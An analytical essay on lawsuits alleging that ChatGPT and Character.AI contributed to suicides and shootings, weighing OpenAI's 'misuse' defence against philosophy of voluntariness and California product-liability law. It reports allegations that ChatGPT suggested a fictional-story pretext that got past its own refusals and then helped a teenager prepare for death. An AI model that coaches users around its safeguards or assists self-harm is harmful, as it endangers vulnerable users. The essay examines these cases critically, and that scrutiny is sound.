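In 2018, Stanley and colleagues studied 1,640 patients at Veterans Affairs emergency departments in the United States, comparing those who received a safety plan and follow-up phone calls with those who received usual care. Over six months, 3.0% of the first group and 5.3% of the second attempted suicide or showed other suicidal behaviour. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* reports this as a reduction of about 45%. It amounts to roughly one fewer person for every 44 who got the plan. Patients who got the plan were also about twice as likely to attend a mental health appointment.

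Stanley's study was not randomised, although *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* calls it a randomised trial. The care patients got depended on which hospital they went to, so other differences between the hospitals could explain some of the gap. The phone calls may also explain much of it. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations* found that plans appeared to work better as part of wider care than alone. Across studies of adults, the youth safety planning review gives a relative risk of 0.57 for suicidal behaviour, which is close to Stanley's result. It describes the evidence for young people as more limited, and several of the people in the lawsuits were teenagers.

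### People who may not be ambivalent

Some people have a settled wish to die. *Prevalence and characteristics of older adults with a persistent death wish* reports on a survey of 21,294 older adults in the Netherlands, of whom 267, or 1.25%, had a persistent wish to die without being severely ill. For most, the wish had lasted a few years, and 50 said they had felt it all their lives. It would be wrong to tell all of them that they secretly want rescue.

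But a person can have a lasting wish to be dead without intending to kill themselves. About half of the 267 described their wish as wanting to fall asleep and not wake up. They were also much older than Sewell Setzer, Adam Raine or Zane Shamblin. A listener who receives one message at night usually can't tell whether the wish is settled or will weaken by morning. Stepping in can prolong the suffering of someone who has made up their mind, which is a real harm, but the person can still reconsider afterwards.

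The evidence for ambivalence is also limited because researchers can interview only people who survived. If those who felt most torn were also the most likely to survive, interviews would overstate how common ambivalence is among people who die. Teismann and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not apply to people who died. Even among survivors, by their figures, only 35% were glad to be alive, while 36% to 43% had mixed feelings and 14% to 22% regretted surviving.

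Video avoids some of this selection. *Can CCTV identify people* used security-camera recordings of suicide attempts in public places, so it didn't rely on anyone's memory. It found possible signs of ambivalence in 45 people, 75% of those recorded. Some hesitated for a long time, and others began to leave, then came back. The researchers had to infer feelings from movements, but a person may hesitate from fear without any wish to live, and someone who is deeply ambivalent may show no visible sign of it.

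## Is it misuse when a distressed user steers a chatbot toward self-harm?

A person torn between living and dying can still type a clear request. OpenAI described Adam Raine's requests as misuse, but company lawyers, AI safety researchers and ordinary speakers don't all mean the same thing by that word. The misuse defence is most persuasive when nobody notices that the word's meaning has changed partway through the argument.

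### What "misuse" means

Under a company's terms of use, misuse is any use the company forbids. For example, OpenAI forbids users from automatically extracting data from its services, presenting ChatGPT's writing as a person's, or bypassing its safeguards. A student who passes off a ChatGPT essay as her own has misused the service, even if she meant no harm, hurt no one and didn't know about the rule.

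AI safety researchers define misuse more narrowly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines it as a user intentionally using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent. One of its examples is a hacker who attacks critical infrastructure. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes a similar category in that report, "malicious use", which means intentionally using AI to cause harm. Under both definitions, breaking a rule without meaning to cause harm isn't misuse.

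Neither definition requires the harm to fall on someone else, so a person who uses a chatbot to hurt himself could fit the wording. But Shah and colleagues were mainly thinking of attackers. They describe the user as "an adversary", and liken misuse to an older definition of malicious use that concerns threats to another person or group. They also point out that societies prevent deliberate harm partly by threatening to punish it. The threat of punishment, especially one as minor as losing a ChatGPT account, does little to deter someone who is thinking of dying.

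In everyday speech, to misuse a thing is to use it wrongly or for something it wasn't meant for. The word usually implies some blame, because the person knew better or should have. Standing on a wheeled office chair to change a light bulb is misuse. But ChatGPT, unlike a chair, has no single obvious purpose. OpenAI offers it for almost any conversation and has trained it, with clinicians' help, to respond to people who talk about suicide. Talking to it about suicide is therefore not misuse in the everyday sense, though asking it for help with dying comes closer.

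A harmful reply that isn't misuse may belong in another of Shah and colleagues' categories. They call it a mistake if the system lacked necessary information, for example if it jokes about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral. They call it misalignment if the cause is in the system or its training, such as a tendency to agree with the user.

Adam Raine's exchange about a fictional character doesn't fit neatly into one category. It probably wasn't a mistake, which requires that the user neither asked for nor intended the harm, because he asked for the information. Misuse requires that the user intended the harm, which is doubtful if he had not decided to die. If training had made ChatGPT too willing to accept his reason, the reply was partly misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect such mixtures and advise developers to combine the remedies for each category. They sort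 risks by remedy, not by blame, so classifying a case as misuse wouldn't show that the developer had met its responsibilities.

### When is a choice voluntary?

Whether a user has chosen a harm depends on how voluntary the choice was. Philosophers have mostly discussed voluntariness in connection with paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. Other people may warn, argue with or plead with him, but they may not compel him for his own benefit.

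Mill made exceptions that apply to many people in a suicidal crisis. His principle does not cover children. He also thought a bystander may seize someone about to walk into a danger they don't know about, because that person doesn't want what is about to happen. He thought someone who knows the risk should only be warned, unless they are delirious or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American philosopher of law Joel Feinberg argued that the state may stop people from harming themselves only if their choice is substantially involuntary, or if it needs to step in temporarily to find out whether it is. Philosophers call this soft paternalism. Hard paternalism would also let the state override fully voluntary choices.

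For Feinberg, a choice is fully voluntary when a competent person makes it with an understanding of the facts and without coercion or manipulation. It also can't result from a temporary state that distorts judgement, such as grief, depression, exhaustion or intoxication. Few choices fully meet this standard, so he asked whether a choice is voluntary enough for what is at stake. The more serious, likely and irreversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. A tired and miserable person can validly cancel a gym membership, but the same state of mind is a good reason to doubt that a decision to die is voluntary enough.

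Feinberg's allowance for a temporary delay suits people in a suicidal crisis, because their intent can change within hours. But the wish to die is not enough to prove that a choice is involuntary. If it were, no choice to die could count as voluntary, and soft paternalism would turn into hard paternalism. Proof requires other evidence, such as the person's age, signs of psychosis, or statements that show they are torn.

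Mill and Feinberg were mainly concerned with coercion. A chatbot that declines to answer doesn't coerce anyone, and respecting people's liberty doesn't require a company to help them with whatever they choose. Refusing therefore needs much less justification than detaining someone. Calling the police about an adult is closer to the coercion that concerned Mill.

### From an attacker to a person in psychosis

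The table lists seven kinds of user who might ask a chatbot similar questions for very different reasons. Its last column applies the safety researchers' definition of misuse to each.

| User | Intends harm? | Settled on it? | Who could be hurt? | Knows it is against the rules? | Misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person planning an attack | Yes | Usually | Someone else | Probably | Yes |
| Novelist | No | Not applicable | Nobody intended | Probably thinks it is allowed | No |
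| Researcher posing as a user in danger | No | Not applicable | Nobody intended | Often | No |
| Adult with a settled wish to die | Yes | Yes | The user | Perhaps | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Ambivalent adult | Partly | No | The user | Perhaps | Doubtful |
| Teenager in distress | Varies | Often not | The user | Perhaps | Doubtful |
| Person in psychosis | Unclear | Unclear | The user, sometimes others | Often not | Usually not |

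The clearest case of misuse is a user planning to attack someone else. Hindustan Times reported that James Gates sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case the following April because they judged the evidence insufficient. If Gates's allegation were true, his wife would have misused ChatGPT in every sense. But OpenAI could not answer him by saying that he had misused it, because he is the alleged victim, not the user. In the suicide cases, the person accused of misuse is also the person who died.

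Suppose a novelist who intends no harm asks a chatbot for help with a scene about suicide. It refuses, then helps after she explains that she is writing a novel. Her explanation got around the refusal, but it was true. If OpenAI's rule against bypassing safeguards covered her, users could break it by telling the truth. A sensible reading must therefore limit the rule to users who get around safeguards through deception or other improper means.

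Deception alone doesn't make something misuse in the safety researchers' sense. A researcher may pose as a suicidal teenager to test whether a chatbot gives a crisis referral. She is lying and may be breaking the terms of service, but she wants to prevent harm. Shah and colleagues recommend that developers test safeguards by trying to misuse their own models, without causing real harm.

The misuse defence is most plausible for an adult with a settled wish to die who knows the facts and lies to get an answer. He has deliberately chosen the result. Mill's principle would count against forcing him to live, but by the same reasoning he would bear much of the responsibility for what he did with the answer. However, a chatbot usually can't tell whether a wish to die is settled, and one that feels permanent during a crisis may pass.

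An ambivalent adult intends to get an answer but has not decided to use it. When the only person at risk is the user, the case for holding him responsible relies largely on his having chosen the harm, and that choice is much less clear if he also hoped someone would stop him. Hesitation doesn't excuse a man who robs a shop in the same way, because his doubts don't affect the shopkeeper's right to be left alone.

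Teenagers fall under Mill's exception for children, and OpenAI now takes a similar view. Brandom (2025), in *OpenAI will apply new restrictions to ChatGPT users under 18*, reported that the company would put "safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens". If a minor used ChatGPT to imagine suicidal scenarios, OpenAI would try to contact the minor's parents. The policy therefore treats an imaginary scenario as a reason for concern rather than an excuse for the request. OpenAI announced the policy five months after Adam Raine died, so it shows what the company later thought teenagers needed, not what rules applied to him.

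Some teenagers also ask openly, as Mathias Habib allegedly did. LBCI reported that his parents alleged ChatGPT was aware he was only 15, so he may not have hidden his age either.

People in psychosis may sincerely believe a false reason they give a chatbot. The California man with bipolar disorder, whose suit Law360 reported, says he shared his delusions with ChatGPT. Someone who believes he has a mission to complete isn't lying when he tells a chatbot about it. He may not recognise the outcome as harm, so it is hard to say that he intends harm. But his delusions appear in the text, so the chatbot has more evidence that something is wrong than it would with a plausible lie.

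A novelist, an ambivalent adult and a teenager could all send the same sentence, so that sentence alone is not enough to tell whether its author is misusing the chatbot. The rest of the conversation may help, but it may not be enough either.

### The misuse defence, step by step

Set out as an argument, the misuse defence has three premises:

1. The user broke the rules.
2. Breaking the rules is misuse.
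3. Misuse moves responsibility for the harm from the company to the user.

The first premise depends on what the rules were. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* quotes a ban on using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm", but what the ban covers is not entirely clear. A person who asks a chatbot whether life is worth living could be using it "for suicide" or to find a reason to stay alive.

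The wording has also changed. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) now forbid the "promotion or facilitation" of suicide and self-harm. This clearly covers encouraging another person to die, but it is less clear whether people can "facilitate" their own suicide by asking about it. This version took effect on 29 October 2025, more than six months after Adam's death, so it doesn't establish which rule he broke. The rule against bypassing safeguards is a better basis for the first premise, at least in the exchange about a character.

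OpenAI's own practice counts against treating every suicidal conversation as a breach of its rules. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it tries to de-escalate when users may be at risk of self-harm and to guide them to support. When it detects someone trying to plan violence, it takes action that can include revoking access. It appears to treat users who plan violence as rule-breakers and suicidal users mainly as people who need help. OpenAI could reply that it can comfort people and still hold them to its rules.

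The second premise is true by definition if misuse means any forbidden use, but false if misuse also requires an intention to cause harm, as it does for safety researchers. For example, a 13-year-old who uses ChatGPT for help with fractions without a parent's consent breaks a rule but doesn't intend to harm anyone.

The argument works only if "misuse" means the same thing in the second and third premises. If it means only rule-breaking, the third premise is implausible, because breaking a rule about consent doesn't make the 13-year-old responsible for whatever ChatGPT then tells her. If it means deliberately causing harm, the third premise is more plausible, but breaking a rule no longer proves misuse. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* ridiculed the company for relying on "he broke the TOS" (terms of service). That ridicule is fair as a response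 to the claim about the terms, but OpenAI also alleges that Adam disguised his intentions, which needs a separate answer.

I have also stated OpenAI's third premise too strongly, since OpenAI says the harm resulted "in whole or in part" from Adam's conduct. A weaker version would be that misuse makes the user at least partly responsible.

Even the weaker version requires that the choice was reasonably free. *Causation and Liability* summarises an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson that one person need not compensate another for an injury if the first person's behaviour was causally irrelevant and the injured person "freely and wittingly caused his injury to himself". The suicide cases put both conditions in doubt. The families allege that the chatbots contributed to the deaths, and a distressed teenager may not have acted freely in Thomson's sense. If a chatbot also encouraged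 the person to die, the company would be relying on a choice that its own product had helped to shape.

The word "moves" in the third premise also suggests a fixed amount of responsibility, so that more for the user means less for the company. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that this is a mistake. Suppose a man lies to a car hire clerk about having a driving licence, and the clerk hands him the keys without asking to see it. The man is to blame for lying, and the clerk for not checking. Blaming the man more doesn't make the clerk's failure any smaller. Courts do have to divide damages so that the shares add up to the total, but a person's share doesn't measure how badly they behaved.

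### The company's side of the argument

A chatbot has to judge a request from text, and a user who gives a false reason replaces information needed for that judgment with something misleading. People normally hold a liar responsible for what he gets others to do. If a woman lends a friend money for rent and he spends it on gambling, she hasn't knowingly paid for his gambling. Feinberg's account of voluntariness also supports the company, since a false belief can make a decision to help less voluntary, just as it can with a decision to take a risk.

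The company can also say that refusing every request about suicide would fail many people who mean no harm, most of whom will never appear in a lawsuit. Novelists write about suicide, students study it, and bereaved relatives try to understand it. Adults who want to talk honestly about despair might stop if the chatbot treated every mention of suicide as an emergency.

Checking users' explanations would create problems, because a company would have to ask for proof that someone was writing a novel, search their other conversations, or contact people who knew them. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* reported that OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, because ChatGPT conversations are so private, and that the company had eased its safeguards around fictional scenarios in February. Both decisions gave adults more privacy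 or freedom, and critics who want them reversed should accept that some users would lose some of it.

These are good reasons not to refuse everything, but they don't justify every answer. A novelist can usually write a convincing scene without practical details that a person in danger could use to harm themselves. A chatbot could leave those details out and still discuss the character's grief, the family's reaction and the aftermath. Writers would therefore lose less than if the only options were full help and total refusal.

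Privacy is also a stronger reason for a chatbot not to contact outsiders than for it to answer a question. The chatbot can decline to answer without telling anyone what the user wrote, and it can consider earlier messages in the same conversation without searching anything else. If those messages describe suicidal thoughts, the user has already disclosed what a later false reason for asking would conceal. Similarly, the friend who lends money has less of an excuse if the borrower told her an hour earlier that he was on his way to the casino.

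### Was it a safeguard if a bare claim got past it?

How much a possibly false reason should lower a chatbot's estimate of the risk depends on who is likely to give it. Suppose 90 writers and 10 people in danger ask the same question about suicide. The chatbot first refuses them all, and 81 of the writers then explain that they are working on a story.

If only one of the people in danger gives the same explanation, 82 people will have given it, and about 1% of them will be in danger. The explanation is then very informative, because the estimated risk was 10% without it. If six of the people in danger give it, 87 people will have given it, and about 7% of them will be in danger, which is only slightly lower than the original 10%.

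Now suppose the chatbot tells everyone that it can help if the question is for a story, and nine of the ten people in danger take the hint. Ninety people then give that explanation, and nine of them, or 10%, are in danger. The explanation no longer helps identify who is in danger, because people in danger are just as likely to give it as writers are. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son such a hint.

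The invented numbers show where the company's argument about lost information can fail. A safeguard that accepts a claim anyone can make is only as reliable as the people making it. If the company has decided that the chatbot will answer users who give a fictional reason, giving one looks less like bypassing a safeguard and more like using the chatbot in a way the company allowed.

A weak safeguard can still do some good, even if some users get past it. In the example with six people in danger, the other four didn't try again after the refusal. Since the most dangerous part of a crisis can be short, even a brief interruption might help them. But a company shouldn't claim that a safeguard keeps people out if it only slows them down. The company would have a much better argument if a user needed many attempts and an elaborate deception to get past the safeguard than if one short sentence was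 enough.

### Breaking a rule that exists to protect you

OpenAI lists its ban on promoting or facilitating suicide under the heading "Protect people", so the person who breaks that rule may also be one of the people it protects. Similarly, a primary school may forbid pupils to leave the grounds at lunchtime and also keep the gate locked. If a seven-year-old finds the gate unlocked and wanders off, he has broken the rule, and the school has failed to protect him. The school can tell him off, but it can't use his disobedience to excuse the unlocked gate, because the lock is there for children who disobey.

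Rules that protect adults from themselves sometimes shift responsibility to the person who breaks them. A climbing centre may post a sign telling customers not to use the advanced wall without training. If an experienced adult ignores the sign and sprains an ankle, most people would hold him responsible, since he understood the warning and could have followed it. The centre would have less of an excuse if he had been visibly confused, or if staff had told him which box to tick to skip the training.

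OpenAI could defend its rule against self-harm as that kind of warning, but it would then have to show that the user was able to heed it. If it defends the rule as protection for people who may not be able to make a sound choice, breaking the rule is one sign that a user needs protecting. An adult with a settled wish to die might be able to heed a warning, but a suicidal 16-year-old is much better described as someone who may not be able to make a sound choice, even if he lied about why he was asking.

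## How does the law treat misuse by the person who was harmed?

California law defines product misuse much more narrowly than OpenAI's terms of use do. Under the state's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence only if the company proves that the misuse was too extraordinary to foresee and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. This defence would fail if the company had expected the misuse, even if the user broke several of OpenAI's rules.

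However, the instruction is part of product law, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product. It pleads misuse in case it loses that argument. If it wins, neither this defence nor the strictest kind of claim would apply.

### Is a chatbot a product?

If a chatbot is a product, a family can sue under strict liability. They must prove that the product was defective and that the defect contributed to the death, but not that the company was careless. If the chatbot is a service, they must prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care.

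The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in which Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Megan Garcia's claims over her son Sewell's death go ahead. Character.AI had argued that its app was a service, not a product. Conway noted that courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, but she relied on a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the Lyft app had distracted the driver. The judge in that case treated the app as a product because the claim was about how the app worked, not the ideas it expressed.

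Conway made the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. In her view, the harmful conversations were possible only because of those defects.

This line is harder to draw for a chatbot than for Lyft. A screen can distract a driver whatever its words mean, but Adam Raine's parents object largely to what ChatGPT told him. ChatGPT answered him when he said he was building a character. OpenAI could call that answer an expression of information, while his parents could argue that it resulted from a design that accepted almost any reason for asking.

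Conway applied Florida law. She refused to let the company appeal early, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and the settlement then ended the case. California judges may find her reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

National Law Review contrasts two 2023 rulings in California on whether social media is a product or a service. A state judge found that Facebook was more like a service, while a federal judge asked whether each disputed feature worked like a product. In the coordinated ChatGPT cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings. The court will have to choose one of these approaches or find another.

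### OpenAI's arguments in the shooting suits

OpenAI has made the same argument in suits over two mass shootings. In three suits over the 2025 attack at Florida State University, it told a federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product and that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026). In another suit over the same attack, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026). In late November, OpenAI was still seeking dismissal, this time of amended suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

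The other shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's first account in June 2025 without telling the police. The plaintiffs in 41 suits allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the case fell below its threshold for contacting them.

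In November, OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss those suits. Infobae reported that the company called ChatGPT a dynamic online service rather than a fixed, tangible product. OpenAI also argued that the account's use fell from an average of about 30 messages a day to about three after October 2025, and that none of its more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

California requires psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, and a plaintiff invoked that duty against OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it should not have to meet that standard, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*. OpenAI's argument has some force, since therapists examine patients and are licensed. But rejecting this duty would not settle whether OpenAI must take reasonable care over what ChatGPT tells its own users.

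Rulings in the shooting suits on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect the suicide cases. The suits are less useful on misuse, because the plaintiffs did not type the messages. OpenAI can argue that it could not foresee the Tumbler Ridge shooting, since the messages never mentioned the school. That argument is also weaker in the suicide cases, because Adam Raine and Zane Shamblin allegedly told ChatGPT about the harm that followed.

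The Tumbler Ridge judge may not reach the product question for some time. OpenAI has also asked to have the case heard in British Columbia, which would mean a Canadian court taking over. That request was on the agenda for 17 December.

### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

OpenAI and Character.AI also rely on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the power of courts as well as legislatures to penalise speech. A company that persuades a judge that chatbot replies are protected speech might defeat both a product claim and a negligence claim.

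In Garcia, Character.AI argued that its users have a right to receive the characters' messages. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men whom the law barred from buying beer. But the company still had to show that the model's output was speech in the constitutional sense.

Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Character.AI had compared its characters to those in video games. The Supreme Court had protected games because they communicate ideas, so Conway wanted an explanation of how the two were alike. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person still makes an expressive choice after leaving the decision to a large language model.

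Conway left Character.AI free to raise its free speech argument again with more evidence, so the many reports that treat her ruling as a decision that chatbots have no free speech protection overstate it. FIRE, a group that defends free speech, calls her analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. That is a fair criticism of how little attention she gave to listeners, who can have a right to read something even if nobody meant to express it.

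The older cases mostly favour the companies. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, an American Enterprise Institute commentary, quotes Character.AI's argument that courts have consistently dismissed such claims against media companies, including those over suicides by minors. In 1988, a California appeals court rejected a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. The court held that the First Amendment protected the songs and that the suicide was not a foreseeable enough result of releasing them.

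A federal appeals court reached a similar result in 1991 in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. Two people had become seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* quotes a warning that the threat of liability could "seriously inhibit" people who want to share ideas. But the court suggested that software might be a product if it failed to do what it was designed to do.

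Osbourne recorded a song for the public and knew nothing about the teenager who would hear it, whereas ChatGPT had Adam's messages and wrote its reply only for him. This difference strengthens the family's argument that the harm was foreseeable, but it doesn't prove that the reply falls outside the First Amendment, because private letters are also speech.

Giving chatbot replies no protection at all also carries risks. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a warning that a government could then forbid chatbots to express views it dislikes about gender or marriage. A court could avoid that result and still allow some of the families' claims. Requiring an age check or an alert to a parent need not depend on which opinions a chatbot expresses, but awarding damages for one sentence comes much closer to punishing speech.

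In the Florida State litigation, a widow argues that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Her position and the company's are both legal arguments, not court rulings.

### Does Section 230 apply?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of information someone else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post therefore usually has to sue the writer, not Facebook. The law defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it.

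This other provider is hard to identify for an ordinary ChatGPT reply. The user supplied the question and other people wrote the training text, but OpenAI's model generated the answer. OpenAI could argue that the answer only rearranges what others wrote. That argument might work for a reply that copied a web page, but it is weaker when ChatGPT tells a teenager that it has seen a side of him his brother never saw.

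Section 230 fits some Character.AI messages better than others. If a user typed a greeting and the site displayed it unchanged, the user provided that text. Sewell may likewise have provided the text of any reply he rewrote himself, but he did not provide the model's next reply. A court would therefore have to go through the conversation message by message.

Conway did not rule on Section 230. *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, finds that many early chatbot suits have gone ahead on theories that don't depend on it, such as defective design. Courts disagree even about whether Section 230 protects software that only selects other people's posts. In 2024, a federal appeals court allowed some claims over TikTok's recommendations, but in 2025 a New York appeals court held that Section 230 protected similar recommendations.

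In February 2026, a California judge tentatively refused to dismiss the state's suit over TikTok features that allegedly keep children scrolling, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). If a company can be liable for how it presents other people's videos, it is hard to see why it should be immune for text its own model generated. But the ruling was tentative and concerned a different kind of product.

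### When is misuse foreseeable?

California product law distinguishes between misuse that a manufacturer should expect and misuse that it need not expect. For example, a ladder maker should expect some customers to stand on the top step, even if a label tells them not to, but need not expect someone to ride a bicycle across a ladder laid between two roofs. The jury takes misuse into account both when it decides whether the product was defective and when it considers the company's defence.

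In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court set out two tests for a defective design, and juries can use either. Under one of them, the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. A family that sues doesn't have to show that the user followed the instructions.

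A parent might say that no ordinary person expects a homework assistant to help a child prepare for death. OpenAI could respond that ordinary people have no settled expectations about how a language model should handle a long conversation with someone in crisis. The court later limited this test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience, so a judge might not let jurors use it if the case depended on how OpenAI trained the model. Jurors could more easily judge a case in which the chatbot directly answered a simple request.

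Under the risk-benefit test, the family must first show that the design contributed to the harm. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what users would have lost. OpenAI could argue that novelists and students would lose out if ChatGPT refused every request about self-harm.

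The families would also need evidence about safer designs. National Law Review suggests that the usual analysis may fit AI badly, because no programmer writes a model's individual replies. That makes it hard to identify the line of code that went wrong, but a family could propose safeguards that don't depend on finding it, such as ending the conversation or alerting a parent after a message about an attempt.

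OpenAI later introduced parental alerts, which helps show that they were feasible. Whether a jury may hear about the alerts could depend on whether the chatbot counts as a product. California generally doesn't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, because companies might then hesitate to make improvements. But its supreme court held in 1974 that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability.

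If the family proves a defect, the company can still raise the misuse defence, but it must prove that the misuse was unforeseeable. A court is very unlikely to find that suicidal conversations were, because OpenAI had prepared for them. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* quotes OpenAI's statement that the "guardrails" made ChatGPT repeatedly refuse many of Adam's questions. That statement helps OpenAI show that it took care, but it is also evidence that OpenAI expected such questions.

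Courts might treat an elaborate workaround differently. No court has decided whether Adam's statement about a character was foreseeable misuse, but OpenAI would have a hard time proving that it was unforeseeable, because ChatGPT itself had suggested that reason.

### Does suicide break the chain of cause?

A later act can be a superseding cause, meaning it is so independent of a company's carelessness that the law no longer holds the company responsible for what follows. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause. A driver who broke a man's leg, for example, would be liable for the injury but not for the man's suicide a year later.

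A California appeals court allowed exceptions in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a family alleged that the defendants' threats and accusations had driven a man to suicide. The court held that people who intend to cause serious mental distress can be liable if that distress is a substantial factor in a suicide. People who are only negligent are liable if they cause a mental condition in which the victim can't resist the impulse to die, but not if he understands what he is doing and could stop himself.

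Under *Tate*, families in negligence cases would have to argue that the person had lost control, while the company would argue that the choice was still the person's own. Research on ambivalence does not fully support either claim. Adam wrote about fear and a little hope, and he wanted someone to find evidence of his plan. Those messages suggest that he might have stopped, which could help OpenAI under a strict reading of *Tate*. They also suggest that a better reply could have helped him.

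Courts have been more willing to hold someone responsible for a suicide that person was supposed to prevent. In 1968, the California Supreme Court allowed a claim against a hospital over the suicide of a patient it had admitted after an earlier attempt. When a hospital has to take precautions because a patient may try to kill himself, his suicide can't automatically excuse its failure to take them.

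The same court limited that duty in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* in 1988. Kenneth Nally, 24, had received counselling from pastors before his suicide. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a mental health professional. The court held that counsellors who aren't therapists have no general duty to make such referrals, even if they can foresee the danger. Hospitals are different because they take charge of their patients. The judges also worried that people would stop offering informal help if they could be sued for it.

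OpenAI can argue that a chatbot resembles the pastors more than the hospital. That argument would be strong against a claim that ChatGPT merely failed to call Adam's parents, but it is weaker against the claim that ChatGPT gave him dangerous information and helped him prepare. The pastors were not liable for failing to act, but nobody alleged that they had supplied the means. California law generally expects everyone to take reasonable care not to create a danger, whether or not they have a duty to rescue people from one.

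Conway made a similar distinction under Florida law. Garcia conceded that Character.AI had no physical custody of Sewell, and Conway found no support for treating control over the app as equivalent to custody. She still found that the company owed a duty, because it had allegedly released something that created a foreseeable risk and was in a position to control that risk. She did not decide whether the suicide was a superseding cause.

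The closest commercial comparison is a group of lawsuits against Amazon by families whose relatives ended their lives with a product bought on its site. A federal judge in Seattle dismissed one of them in 2023, partly because the buyers already knew the product was dangerous. A state trial judge let similar claims proceed, but a Washington appeals court reversed that decision in 2024 and treated suicide as a superseding cause. The families then appealed to the state supreme court.

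Those suits concerned Washington law, so they don't settle the issue in California. The facts also differ. Amazon had received warnings about the deaths, according to the families who sued it, but it sold an ordinary product to people it had never spoken to. ChatGPT allegedly discussed each person's plans with them. Knowledge of the danger also matters less in the ChatGPT suits, because those families claim that ChatGPT made their relatives more likely to attempt suicide, not that their relatives were unaware that suicide is fatal.

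### What can terms of use do?

A minor in California can make most contracts, but can cancel them before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies within that period, the heirs or the representative of the estate can cancel them. Adam's parents could therefore probably cancel any agreement he made with OpenAI.

In Florida, Garcia cancelled whatever contract her son had made with Character.AI and asked for the money and data the company had gained from him. Judge Conway let that claim go ahead without deciding whether a valid contract had existed.

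If the contract were cancelled, OpenAI could no longer rely on Adam's promise to follow its rules, but it could still tell a jury that ChatGPT had warned him and that he gave a false reason. The terms would then be evidence about his conduct, not a barrier to the suit.

Adults such as Zane Shamblin and Alice Carrier can't cancel a contract on the basis of age. But a company can't use a contract to avoid strict liability for a defective product that injures a consumer, so OpenAI has another reason to insist that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. California courts also won't enforce agreements that excuse fraud, deliberate injury or gross negligence (an extreme lack of care).

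In a wrongful death suit, the relatives sue for their own losses, and they never agreed to any terms themselves. Still, California courts have rejected such claims when the person who died was an adult who had signed a release before a dangerous sport, because that person had agreed to bear the risk. A rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm prohibits that use but doesn't require the user to accept the risk that ChatGPT will help with it.

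Disclaimers work better in other kinds of cases. Quinn Emanuel describes *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia judge rejected a defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because the warnings meant no reasonable reader would take the output as fact. Those warnings concern errors, and the Raines' complaint isn't about errors.

### What AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore can't tell a jury that ChatGPT acted autonomously and that nobody at the company is responsible for what it wrote.

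The law barely changes the misuse defence. Companies can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. For example, OpenAI couldn't argue that ChatGPT acted on its own when it accepted Adam's fictional reason, but it could argue that he caused the harm by giving a false reason. It could also try to show that no reasonable developer would have predicted the reply.

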